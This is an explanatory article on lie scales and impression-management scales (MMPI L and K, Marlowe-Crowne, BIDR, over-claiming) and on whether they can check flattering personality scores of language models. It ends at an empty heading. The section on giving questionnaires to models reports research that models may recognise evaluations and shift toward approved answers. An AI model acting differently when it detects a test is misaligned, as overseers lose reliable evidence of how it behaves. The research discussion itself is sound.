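# Lie scales and impression-management scales as checks on language model personality scores

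## Personality scores and the problem of flattering answers

Lie scales and impression-management scales are sets of questionnaire items that help a psychologist judge whether people have described themselves too favourably. They are types of validity scale, which is any set of items or index that shows whether a tester can interpret the other answers on a test. Researchers now also give personality questionnaires to large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots, and publish profiles that describe one model as agreeable, for example, or another as anxious. Developers train these models to give answers that people like, so a pleasant profile may reflect how a model treats its users, or only how it has learned to answer questionnaires.

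### How ratings become a score

A trait inventory is a questionnaire that scores traits by adding up the answers to its items. Most inventories in this field measure the "Big Five": agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood). Each item is a short statement, and the respondent rates how well it fits, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Some inventories instead use forced choice, in which the respondent compares two statements rather than rating each one separately.

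Keying determines whether agreeing or disagreeing with an item raises the score. Under the scoring rules of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of items, a forward-keyed item earns 1 point for "very inaccurate" and 5 for "very accurate". A reverse-keyed item earns 5 points for "very inaccurate" and 1 for "very accurate". The scorer then sums the points.

In an invented example, Marta fills in a four-item agreeableness scale twice, once for an anonymous survey and once while applying for a job as a hospital receptionist.

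| Item | Keying | Survey rating | Points | Job application rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I make time for people who are upset. | forward | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I give others the benefit of the doubt. | forward | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I hold grudges. | reverse | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Other people's problems bore me. | reverse | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | 14 | | 18 |

A total of 14 means nothing until someone compares it with other people's totals. The T-score does this by rescaling, so that the comparison population has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10:

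T = 50 + 10 × (total − population mean) / population standard deviation

If the population averages 14 with a standard deviation of 2.5, Marta's survey total gives a T-score of 50, which is exactly average. Her application total gives 66, which is higher than about 19 in 20 people if the scores follow a bell curve. She changed each of the four answers by only one step, and none of them would strike a reader as a boast.

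Reverse-keyed items guard against yea-saying, the tendency to agree with items whatever their content, and its opposite, nay-saying. A respondent who marked 5 for every item would score 5, 5, 1 and 1, a total of 12, and one who marked 1 for every item would get the same total. Balanced keying cancels out both habits, but it doesn't correct Marta's score, because she agreed more with the nice statements and less with the nasty ones, just as a more agreeable person would.

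The algebra shows why. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each rating as a sum:

rating = m ± (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and b is the tendency to agree. The sign is plus for forward-keyed items and minus for reverse-keyed ones. Let F be the average rating on the forward items and R the average on the reverse items, before any flipping. The trait estimate is m + (F − R)/2, and the yea-saying estimate is (F + R)/2 − m. Marta's survey answers have F = 3.5 and R = 2.5, so her trait estimate is 3.5 and her yea-saying is zero. Her application answers have F = 4.5 and R = 1.5, so her trait estimate rises to 4.5 while her yea-saying stays at zero, and all of her exaggeration is counted as agreeableness.

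### Why self-reports flatter

Psychologists have good reasons to use self-reports. In *The Self-Report Method*, Paulhus and Vazire point out that questionnaires are cheap and that people have observed themselves in more situations than anyone else has, including private ones. The answers are also informative. Self-ratings on the Big Five correlate at about .40 to .60 with the pooled ratings of people who know the respondent well, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with observed behaviour tends to be lower.

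But respondents may have a stake in how their answers look. Socially desirable responding means answering in the direction that others approve of, whatever the cause. Psychologists call it impression management when the respondent is trying to influence an audience, whether by mild exaggeration or by lying. Self-deceptive enhancement is an overly favourable self-description that the respondent believes. Marta at the hospital is probably managing an impression. A man who sincerely thinks he never holds a grudge, though his sisters could list several, is deceiving himself.

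Test instructions are meant to reduce flattering answers. One standard IPIP form asks people to describe themselves as they are now, "not as you wish to be in the future", and promises to keep the answers confidential. It also asks them to compare themselves with people of their own sex and roughly their own age, which is an odd request for a chatbot because it has neither.

Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, attribute the inflation to both how popular an item sounds and how much the person responds to that. They imagine two equally extraverted people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair. Jill responds only to the behaviour an item describes, while Jack also shifts his rating according to how popular the item sounds. On a neutral item, they give the same answer. In data from 1,698 Swedish-speaking participants, the average item rating was 2.56 on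 a scale from 0 to 4, above the midpoint. Items with higher averages were also more closely related to people's scores for impression management (a correlation of .31 across items) and self-deception (.37). These moderate correlations fit the explanation, though some of the people who claim popular qualities presumably have them.

The effect of inflated scores depends on the comparison. Paulhus and Vazire note that personality researchers worry mainly about people inflating their scores by different amounts, because this distorts their ranking. A survey researcher who wants the average level gets a wrong answer even if everyone inflates equally. Studies of language models can have both problems because they rank models against one another and compare them with human norms.

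### Giving the questionnaire to a model

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of it. To test one, a researcher turns the questionnaire items into prompts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used a separate prompt for each item, containing a short biography for the model to adopt, the statement, and the numbered response options. The study ranked the options by the probability the model gave each one and took the ranking as the model's choice. With one item per prompt, earlier answers cannot influence later ones. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) instead put a whole questionnaire into one prompt and had 22 models write out their answers to 11 inventories in Russian. It repeated the runs at several temperatures, a setting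 that controls the randomness of the output.

The pressure towards approved answers comes from how developers train an assistant. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, divide training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection, producing a base model. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant with preferred behaviour. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes several possible stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust the model towards answers that a separate reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers without a reward model. Nobody at any stage checks what the model says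 about itself against its internal states. A trainer who prefers warm replies to surly ones is teaching the model a way of talking, and its response to an agreeableness item is a sample of that way of talking.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) finds that models score higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation after post-training, and lower on neuroticism. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, tested 67 models both as base models and after post-training. Scores for a warm, absorbed, meaning-filled self-description rose in 62 of the 67, by .20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The base models had to answer in a different format from the post-trained models, which may account for some of the rise. Willingness to admit distress, flaws or loss of control hardly changed on average, but it changed a lot in individual models,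 falling from .47 to .08 in one of them.

Plisiecki and colleagues describe this suppression as socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the people who prepared the training data manage the impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) defines socially desirable responding by what respondents believe others prefer. But a model could give approved answers without any such belief or motive when it answers, which is a reason to leave the cause out of the definition.

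Models do not always look good on these tests, however. Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all the models they tested. Yea-saying could explain some of that, since a model that tends to answer "yes" will score high on a checklist where every "yes" counts as a symptom. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item inventory with near-balanced keying to 56 models, and attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models to yea-saying or nay-saying, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Once they separated out this bias, the models clustered near the midpoint of each trait. Most were open models of modest size, and the bias was weaker in the proprietary ones. Still, researchers should rule out yea-saying before concluding that a model is giving flattering answers.

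### What a good score can mean

An artifact of optimization is a trait score that training has changed without a matching change in behaviour outside the test. A high agreeableness score alone is not evidence of an artifact. Because the definition concerns a change, the natural evidence is a comparison of the same model before and after training. Training must also be the cause, which excludes a score that is high only because most items are keyed in the same direction. The definition also requires a criterion, an outside measure that the score should predict, such as observed behaviour.

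Post-training may raise a model's agreeableness score without changing its behaviour. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked for this mismatch in four pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Besides giving the models questionnaires, they measured the probability each model assigned to 520 possible replies to real requests for advice or conversation. Earlier work with human raters had linked these replies to particular values and traits. Instruction tuning raised prosocial questionnaire scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the matching scores from the replies rose in seven and fell in five.

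The replies can in principle reflect the traits that the questionnaires measure, because people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. Training shifted the models' replies in broadly similar ways across the pairs, but not in the ways that the questionnaires indicated. The probability of a prepared reply is also a proxy for conduct, and a less direct measure than observing what a model does over a long conversation.

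Alternatively, post-training may have changed the model's behaviour along with its score. Serapio-García and colleagues showed that the two can change together, at least in 2023 models and with prompts rather than training. They used trait adjectives to set a model's personality at one of nine levels, which changed both its test answers and the social media posts it wrote. If post-training has the same effect, the high score is accurate. Training a trait into a model on purpose doesn't make the trait fake, just as a nurse's patience is real even if she learned it on the job.

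Another possibility is that the model may answer differently only when it recognises a test. Okada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models detect an evaluation and shift towards approved answers. Questionnaires make recognition easy. When Song and colleagues asked models which value or trait an item measured, accuracy on an index from 0 to 1 averaged between .69 and .83 for standard questionnaires, and .09 for the everyday replies. They then rewrote the items to hide their purpose, so that "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the rewritten Big Five questionnaire, a model's answers to items about the same trait were much less consistent with one another. This shows that obvious wording contributes to the consistent profiles, although recognising the trait is not quite the same as recognising a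 test.

Test recognition can also undermine the behavioural tasks used to check personality scores. If a model can tell that a task is an evaluation, it may behave well there too. The researcher will then see higher scores accompany better behaviour and conclude that the trait is real.

A useful check must flag a model whose good score comes with no change in conduct, or whose improvement appears only during testing. It must not flag a model that has actually become kinder to deal with. The trait inventory cannot distinguish these cases alone, because a model could give the same ratings in all three.

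*Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* reports that the most common remedy for flattering answers from people is to add a measure of socially desirable responding. A lie scale lists uncommon virtues, such as never hesitating to go out of one's way for someone in trouble, and claiming many of them is a sign of false self-praise. Well-known tools of this general kind include the L and K scales of the MMPI, a long clinical inventory, and the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Psychologists built them to catch people who idealise themselves. For language models, the question is whether such a scale can identify good scores that are an artifact of optimization without also flagging models that have earned theirs.

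## How lie and impression-management scales are built and scored

A lie scale uses a few of a respondent's answers to judge the rest. A high score doesn't show directly that the respondent lied, so the psychologist has to infer it. Sometimes the reason for inferring it is that the respondent claimed virtues hardly anyone has, and sometimes it is that the respondent answered like patients who were ill but had normal test results. The reason matters because it determines what else, apart from distortion, could produce the same score.

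### The L scale

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire about symptoms, beliefs and habits. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley developed it at the University of Minnesota around 1940 to help diagnose hospital patients. They chose items for the clinical scales by comparing the answers of patients and non-patients. If depressed patients answered an item differently from non-patients, it could go into the depression scale, largely regardless of its content.

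A personality questionnaire only works if people read the items and answer them accurately. In *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual*, Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2020) distinguish responses unrelated to an item's meaning, such as blank, random or fixed answers, from over-reporting and under-reporting, in which the respondent slants the answers. Under-reporting is a particular worry in job screening and custody disputes, where people have obvious reasons to look good. Hathaway and McKinley included a scale to detect it in the original MMPI, called the L scale, for "Lie".

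The L scale in the MMPI-2, the 1989 revision of the MMPI, has 15 items. They describe small failings that most people would admit to, and each "false" answer earns a point. One item, which Macmillan's *A Sample of MMPI-2 Scales* gives in shortened form, is about sometimes wanting to swear. Some people really never want to, so a single point is not a concern, but someone who denies 12 such failings is harder to believe.

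The psychologist first concludes that at least some of the denials are untrue, because so few people could truthfully make them all, and then assumes that a person who distorted these answers also distorted the clinical ones. Both steps can fail. *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales*, a set of training slides from the University of Minnesota Press (2015), lists poor insight, very traditional values, and a habit of answering "false" to everything as possible reasons for a high L score besides intentional under-reporting. The last is a serious problem because every item on the scale is keyed "false", so a respondent who marked "false" throughout would score 15 out of 15.

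Even when the inference is right, a high L score means only that low scores on the clinical scales are no longer good evidence of health. It doesn't show that the person is hiding an illness.

### K and the K-correction

The purpose of the L items is easy to see, and a respondent with some sense of how tests work can admit to wanting to swear while still denying more serious problems. Hathaway and his student Paul Meehl therefore developed a subtler scale, K. Alperin (1995) describes how they did so in *Development of a K-correction Factor for the MMPI-A*.

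Meehl built a scale called N by comparing people who had abnormal profiles but no psychiatric condition with patients who had matching profiles, and keeping the items that distinguished the two groups. The scale was meant to measure "plus-getting", a tendency to get high scores on tests like the MMPI. Correcting for N reduced false alarms, but the scale contained so much psychiatric content that the correction also made severely ill patients look less ill than they were.

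Meehl and Hathaway then studied 25 men and 25 women in psychiatric care who had diagnoses such as alcoholism or psychopathic personality, but who had normal profiles and a T-score of 60 or more on L. Their tests had missed their illness, so they had probably answered defensively. The researchers compared their answers with those of the original comparison group of non-patients and kept the 22 items on which the response rates differed by at least 30 per cent.

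This scale worked adequately for most people, but patients with severe depression or schizophrenia tended to score low on it, and a correction based on it made their profiles look too mild. To offset that, Meehl and Hathaway added eight items that separated such patients from non-patients. They chose these from items on which a group of men trained in psychology gave stable answers even when told to fake. The result was the 30-item K scale. Answering "false" raises the score on 29 of the items, including one about often feeling useless.

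One test of K used borderline profiles, with T-scores between 65 and 80, where it was hard to tell patients from non-patients. People with a K score above 50 were classified as patients, and those below 50 as non-patients. This rule correctly classified 72 per cent of patients and 61 per cent of non-patients among men, and 66 and 59 per cent among women. It did better than a coin toss but misclassified about four in ten non-patients. Another study had an overall hit rate of 85 per cent.

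A high K score therefore suggests that a person answers the way defensive patients do. But contented people may answer that way too, because someone who seldom feels useless will truthfully say so. The University of Minnesota Press slides list both defensiveness and psychological well-being as possible reasons for a high K. They also describe K as a measure of unintentional under-reporting and L as a measure of the intentional kind.

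K was supposed to do more than raise a flag. In 1948 McKinley, Hathaway and Meehl proposed adding a fraction of it to the clinical scores:

corrected score = raw score + weight × K

They tested different weights on each clinical scale to find which best separated patients with the relevant diagnosis from the comparison group. On some scales no weight helped, but five scales received a correction, shown here for an invented patient, Daniel, who has a raw K score of 20.

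| Clinical scale | Weight | Daniel's raw score | Added for K | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hs (hypochondriasis) | 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Pd (psychopathic deviate) | 0.4 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Pt (psychasthenia, an anxiety-related disorder) | 1.0 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Sc (schizophrenia) | 1.0 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Ma (hypomania) | 0.2 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

About 70 per cent of Daniel's corrected scores on Pt and Sc comes from K, and only about 30 per cent comes from his answers on those scales. With the same clinical answers and a K of 10, he would have scored 18 on Pt and 19 on Sc. The psychologist then converts the corrected scores to T-scores using norms that also include K, so the correction roughly raises the profiles of people whose K is above average and lowers the rest. In effect, the better adjusted a person claims to be, the more the correction adds for unreported illness. This makes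 Daniel's profile more accurate if he was hiding symptoms, but makes him look ill if he is healthy.

McKinley and his colleagues warned that their weights were best for their own sample, in which they were separating mostly hospital inpatients from ordinary Minnesotans, and that other uses might need different weights. The publisher still changed its printed profile sheets that year to make the correction routine. Alperin's new weights for adolescents did not make the test better at telling patients from non-patients. Pearson, which distributes the MMPI, now tells users that the correction doesn't improve the validity of the clinical scales and sometimes reduces it.

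### Exaggerated, random and fixed answers

The F ("Infrequency") scale works in the opposite direction from L. Each of its original 64 items had a scored answer that no more than 10 per cent of the comparison group gave, such as agreeing that something is wrong with one's mind. The MMPI-2 keeps 60 of these items. A person who reports many rare problems may be exaggerating, but severely ill people report them too, and people who answer at random choose rare answers far more often than people who answer honestly.

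The MMPI-2 introduced two scales that help to separate these possibilities. VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) detects random answering with pairs of items that are similar or opposite in meaning. The developers examined the correlations among all 567 items and picked strongly related pairs in which certain combinations of answers would be contradictory. In an invented example, a person would contradict themselves by saying both that they sleep soundly and that they lie awake most nights. Most people give a few contradictory answers, but a person who isn't reading the items gives many more. The University of Minnesota Press slides give the number of pairs as 47, while Pearson gives it as 49.

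TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) measures yea-saying and nay-saying. It has 20 pairs of items with opposite meanings. Answering "true" to both "I am usually cheerful" and "I am usually gloomy" (again invented) would suggest yea-saying, and answering "false" to both would suggest nay-saying. The T-score carries a letter, T or F, showing which way the respondent leans. On either scale, a T-score above 80 indicates that the answers reflect random or fixed marking more than the content of the items.

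Pearson recommends reading the consistency scales first, then F, and only then L and K. The order matters because of how the items are keyed. A bored respondent who marks everything "false" gets 15 out of 15 on L and 29 out of 30 on K, and would look like an extreme case of false self-praise to anyone who skipped the consistency scale TRIN.

### What the MMPI-3 changed

The current version of the test came out in 2020 and has 335 items and 52 scales, ten of which are validity scales. Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2020), in *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation*, keep the letters L and K but call the scales Uncommon Virtues and Adjustment Validity. The test also keeps F, VRIN and TRIN, and adds CRIN, which combines random and fixed inconsistency in one score.

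The new names for L and K, and most of the redesign, come from the MMPI-2-RF, a shorter version from 2008. Its developers pooled the items of L, K and three other under-reporting scales and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to answer alike. The items fell into two groups, one about virtue and one about good adjustment, and the developers built a 14-item scale from each. Eleven of the virtue items came from the old L, and all 14 adjustment items came from the old K. Three items on the virtue scale now add a point when answered "true", so a respondent who marks everything "false" scores 11 out of 14 and no longer gets the maximum.

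The MMPI-3 no longer includes the original clinical scales or the K-correction. The Restructured Clinical scales, which replaced the original ones, never used the correction. Psychologists now read K alongside the clinical scores instead of using it to adjust them. The MMPI-3 also omits the S (Superlative Self-Presentation) scale, which consisted of 50 items that job applicants endorsed more often than people who had taken the test anonymously.

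Renaming the scale from "Lie" to "Uncommon Virtues" seems like an improvement, because the old name implied that high scorers were lying. The manual describes a high scorer as someone who claims moral qualities that people rarely claim, which is true of every high scorer, whether or not the claims are lies.

### The Marlowe-Crowne and Eysenck scales

The MMPI scales came out of psychiatry, and they often confuse a lack of symptoms with flattering self-description. An influential desirability scale that the psychologist Allen Edwards built in the 1950s, largely from MMPI items, had the same problem. Respondents could score high on it either by denying symptoms or by having none to report. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, tried to remove this ambiguity by looking for items that describe behaviour the culture approves of but few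 people manage, and that have as little connection to mental illness as possible.

The Marlowe-Crowne scale has 33 true-or-false items. Answering "true" scores a point on 18 of them and answering "false" scores a point on the other 15, so someone who gives the same answer to every item scores near the middle. The items concern everyday virtues, such as always checking the car before a long drive or feeling no annoyance when somebody calls in a favour. As on L, a high score is supposed to indicate distortion because a person might have a few of these virtues, but hardly anyone has most of them.

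A person is more likely to have a long list of virtues if those virtues tend to occur together. Suppose five virtues are each true of one person in five. If they were independent, only one person in 3,125 would have all five. But they are probably not independent, since a driver who always checks the tyres is likely to be careful about other things. The more the virtues cluster, the more people will score high honestly, and the scale alone can't be used to count them. Crowne and Marlowe themselves came to treat a high score mainly as a sign that the person needs approval, which is a claim about motive and doesn't settle whether the answers are true.

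The British psychologists Hans and Sybil Eysenck included a lie scale in their personality questionnaires. It makes up nine of the 57 items in the Eysenck Personality Inventory of 1964 and 21 of the 90 in the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire of 1975. The lie items are yes-or-no questions, mixed in with those about extraversion and neuroticism so that they don't stand out. One typical question is whether the respondent has ever taken something belonging to another person, however trivial, and another is whether all of their habits are good ones. Answering no to the first or yes to the second adds to the lie score, and researchers usually interpret a high total as a sign that the person was dissimulating.

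The Eysencks suggested that lie scores reflect a stable trait, something like conformity, as well as deliberate pretending. They proposed a way to tell which of the two was at work in a group. Suppose some job applicants decide to look good. They will claim more virtues, which raises their lie scores, and admit to fewer worries, which lowers their neuroticism scores, so the two scores will be negatively correlated across the group. If nobody has a reason to pretend, the correlation should be close to zero, and differences in lie scores probably come from the trait. This is a clever check because it tests whether the circumstances led people to pretend instead of assuming an answer. However, it describes only the group and can't identify which applicants were pretending.

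### The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding

Each scale described so far gives a single score for flattering answers, whatever their origin, although L and K were aimed at different kinds. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus designed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding to separate self-deceptive enhancement from impression management. He developed it from two questionnaires by Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur, one about deceiving oneself and one about deceiving others.

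The standard version has 40 statements, 20 for each component, which respondents rate from 1 ("not true") to 7 ("very true"). The self-deception items are about confidence in one's own mind, such as being completely rational or never regretting a decision. People can be wrong about these things in good faith. The impression-management items are mostly about conduct that respondents must know about, such as breaking a law when there was no risk of getting caught or criticizing a friend behind their back, so a false denial is more likely to be deliberate. In Paulhus's early research, impression-management scores were higher when people answered publicly than when they answered anonymously, while self-deception scores barely changed. This fits the idea that only impression management is aimed at an audience.

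Half of the items in each set are reverse-keyed. After flipping those ratings, the scorer gives one point for every 6 or 7 and nothing for any other rating, so each component runs from 0 to 20. Only emphatic claims are treated as suspicious, because mild agreement with a flattering statement may well be accurate. The rule can make a large difference, as three invented respondents to the impression-management items show. One of them is Marta, the applicant from the hospital.

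| Respondent | Ratings as marked | Average after flipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 5 on the ten forward items, 3 on the ten reverse items | 5 | 0 |
| Tomas | 7 on five forward and 3 on five; 1 on five reverse and 5 on five | 5 | 10 |
| Ines | 7 on every item | 4 | 10 |

Marta and Tomas have the same average rating, but Tomas scores ten points because he makes ten absolute claims, while Marta scores zero because she leans only mildly in the flattering direction throughout. Some researchers use the average instead, which keeps more of the information in the ratings. Studies that score the inventory differently aren't directly comparable.

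Ines's yea-saying raises her score under the extreme-answer rule. Balanced keying puts her average exactly at the midpoint, but the rule gives her a point for each of the ten forward items and subtracts nothing for the ten reverse items. She scores as high as Tomas even though her answers don't describe her. A respondent who marked 1 on every item would get the same score.

A high impression-management score is supposed to mean that the person deliberately made themselves look better to others. Like L and the Marlowe-Crowne scale, it assumes that few people behave this well, so it faces the same objection that some people do. A high score for self-deceptive enhancement means that the person's self-ratings are probably too favourable but that they believe them, so promising confidentiality wouldn't help much.

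### Agentic and communal impression management

Paulhus later decided that the two components differed in more than awareness. The self-deception items are about being strong, clever and in control, which psychologists call agentic qualities. The impression-management items are about being good, considerate and rule-abiding, which are communal qualities. The inventory had therefore mixed up whether respondents believe a flattering claim with whether the claim is agentic or communal. Separating the two gives four kinds of flattering answer, because respondents may or may not believe either kind of claim.

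| | The respondent believes it | The respondent is performing for an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | A manager sincerely thinks his hunches are never wrong. | A candidate for a sales job claims to be fearless. |
| Communal | A man honestly believes that he has never borne anyone ill will. | A parent in a custody case claims never to have raised her voice. |

The original impression-management scale covers only the bottom right cell. An applicant for a sales job may want to seem bold and not care about seeming saintly, so he could inflate every answer relevant to the job and still get a low score on the scale.

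Blasberg, Rogers and Paulhus published the Bidimensional Impression Management Index in 2014 to fill the gap. It has ten items for agentic management and ten for communal management. A high score on either set suggests that the person is probably exaggerating a particular kind of quality, which the older scales don't specify, so the psychologist should be most doubtful of trait scores of the same kind. For instance, a high communal score casts more doubt on agreeableness than on extraversion. Like the older scales, the index counts claims that are unlikely to be true but doesn't show which of them are false.

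### The over-claiming questionnaire

Paulhus and several colleagues avoided that last difficulty with the over-claiming questionnaire, introduced in 2003. Respondents rate how familiar they are with a list of names and terms. The full version has 150, from subjects such as history, science and literature, and one in five is invented. Nobody can be familiar with an invented item, so the researcher knows that any claim to recognize one is false.

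The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. An operator who reports every blip may have sharp eyes or may just be quick to say "yes", and the theory separates the two. In the questionnaire, claiming a real term is a hit and claiming an invented one is a false alarm. Let H be the proportion of real terms that the respondent claims and F the proportion of invented ones (no relation to the MMPI scale). The simplest measures are:

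accuracy = H − F

bias = (H + F) / 2

Accuracy reflects how much respondents know, and bias reflects how readily they claim to know things. In a made-up example, a short questionnaire lists ten real terms (photosynthesis, plate tectonics, half-life, osmosis, centripetal force, antibody, black hole, catalyst, refraction and mitochondrion) and five false ones (meridian valence, isobaric pollen, ferrous tangent, delayed osmium and cubic enzyme). Marta claims to know seven of the real terms and one false one, isobaric pollen. Tomas claims to know nine of the real terms and two false ones.

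| | H | F | Accuracy | Bias | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Tomas | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Someone who looked only at the real terms would conclude that Tomas knows more science. The false alarms suggest that the two know about equally much and that Tomas is readier to say so. The last two columns hold the standard signal-detection versions of the same measures. They use z, the function that converts a proportion into its position on a bell curve:

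d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means the respondent is better at telling real terms from invented ones. The measure c is the respondent's threshold for claiming to know a term, and a negative value means a low threshold. The full questionnaire uses a familiarity scale from 0 to 6 instead of yes or no. The researcher can therefore count ratings of 1 or more as claims, then ratings of 2 or more, and so on, and average the results.

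A strong bias is supposed to mean that the respondent exaggerates. The questionnaire's main advantage over a lie scale is that real virtue or knowledge can't make an invented term familiar. Respondents can still make honest mistakes. Isobaric pollen sounds like something from a biology lesson, so Marta may have sincerely thought she knew it. A larger problem is that the questionnaire measures exaggeration about knowledge, so a researcher who uses it to discount an agreeableness score has to assume that people who overstate their knowledge of science also overstate their kindness.

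## Experiments in which people are told to fake

Lie scales are based on the assumption that people who claim implausibly many virtues are being dishonest. Researchers can test this assumption by telling people to fake. In an instructed-faking experiment, they give the same test with instructions to answer honestly and with instructions to look good (or, in studies of exaggeration, to look ill). They then check whether the validity scale separates the two sets of answers.

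Lie scales should do well when people are told to fake. The researchers know who is faking because they asked for it, everyone in the faking condition distorts in the same direction, and most of them probably distort a lot. A scale that can't separate the groups here is unlikely to detect faking among real job applicants.

### How far people can move their scores

Some experiments assign each participant at random to one instruction. Others have every participant take the test twice, once under each instruction, which removes the ordinary differences between people from the comparison but lets them remember their earlier answers. Either way, researchers usually report the result as Cohen's d:

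d = (mean when faking − mean when honest) / standard deviation

A d of 1 corresponds to roughly 10 points on a T-score.

People can fake a trait inventory when a researcher asks them to. In 1999 Viswesvaran and Ones published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on how much people can shift their scores when told to fake. When one group was told to answer honestly and another to fake, the fakers scored about 0.5 to 0.65 standard deviations higher on the Big Five, counting low neuroticism as the desirable direction. When the same people answered under both instructions, their scores rose by about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations. Marta, the invented hospital applicant, raised her agreeableness total by 1.6 standard deviations, more than these participants did on average.

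A 2002 meta-analysis by Baer and Miller is the main summary of how faking affects the validity scales themselves. It covers studies that compared people who took the MMPI-2 under standard instructions with people told to under-report. The groups differed by an average of 1.25 standard deviations on the under-reporting measures, according to *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts* (Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota, 2022). This difference is large by the standards of psychology and larger than the typical effect of faking on trait scores.

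The revised L and K scales have passed the same kind of test. Sellbom and Bagby, in *Validity of the MMPI-2-RF (Restructured Form) L-r and K-r Scales*, reanalysed three older samples, including clinical ones, and found that both scales could separate under-reporters from people given standard instructions. For the MMPI-3, *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025) randomly assigned 484 students and online volunteers to answer honestly, exaggerate their problems or hide them. All of them completed the MMPI-3 and the CAT-PD, an inventory of traits relevant to personality disorder. The fakers scored 1.04 to 4.87 standard deviations higher than honest respondents on the validity scales meant to detect their kind of distortion.

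That range covers both exaggeration and concealment. The largest values probably come from exaggeration, because honest volunteers report hardly any of the rare symptoms that exaggerators claim. Honest people can easily have a few of the virtues on a lie scale, so there is less room for their scores to differ from those of people concealing problems.

Some volunteers ignore the instruction to fake, which makes a scale look less accurate than it is. A student who answers honestly in the faking condition counts as a miss, though there was no faking to detect. Crighton, Marek and colleagues (2016) therefore checked whether their 257 students had followed the instruction to under-report in *Utility of the MMPI-2-RF Validity Scales in Detection of Simulated Underreporting*.

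### From an average difference to a flag

A psychologist judging a single completed test needs a cut-off, a score above which she treats the answers as suspect. Two numbers describe how well a cut-off works. Sensitivity is the proportion of fakers it flags, and specificity is the proportion of honest people it does not flag. Raising the cut-off improves specificity and lowers sensitivity.

Baer and Miller found an average difference of 1.25 standard deviations between honest and faked scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that clears 90 per cent of honest people will flag only about 49 per cent of fakers. Flagging 70 per cent of fakers while still clearing 90 per cent of honest people would require a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations.

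Published cut-offs can perform far worse than this. In *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample*, Mazza, Monaro and colleagues (2019) gave the MMPI-2-RF to healthy male graduates in their twenties and early thirties. They asked some to answer honestly and others to fake good without making it obvious. Within each group, some men had unlimited time and others had to answer as fast as they could. The researchers then applied the test manual's cut-offs for under-reporting, a T-score of at least 80 on the revised L scale or 70 on the revised K scale.

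The cut-offs flagged 12 of the first 135 men, although 67 of the 135 had faked. Even if all 12 were fakers, the sensitivity was at most 18 per cent. In a second sample of 40, half of whom had faked, the cut-offs flagged nobody.

Strict cut-offs were only part of the problem. Mazza and colleagues also trained several statistical classifiers on the validity scores from the first sample, letting each find its own dividing line, and tested them on the second. The classifiers were right 55 to 65 per cent of the time for men who had answered at their own pace, where guessing would give 50, and at least 90 per cent of the time for men who had to hurry. Each test group had only 20 men, so a single man changes the accuracy by five points, but the gap is too wide for one or two men to explain.

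The likely explanation is that careful faking takes time. A man who answers slowly can notice that his answers look too good to be true and tone them down, whereas a man in a hurry picks the most flattering answer each time. The timings fit this explanation. Among those under no time pressure, fakers took an average of 11.6 minutes over the first 112 items and honest men took 7.5. Classifiers that used only response times were correct in 70 to 75 per cent of cases, somewhat better than those that used only validity scores.

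A psychologist can detect more fakers by lowering the cut-off, but she will also flag more honest people. Gonzalez and colleagues, citing Baer and Miller, note that she will also raise more false alarms if she treats a high score on any one scale as proof of under-reporting, and miss more fakers if she requires high scores on several scales at once. They think an employer with many applicants and few jobs may accept the false alarms, but that in a clinic or a courtroom, where the label can do serious harm, the psychologist should avoid them as far as possible.

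### Why the same flag can be right or wrong

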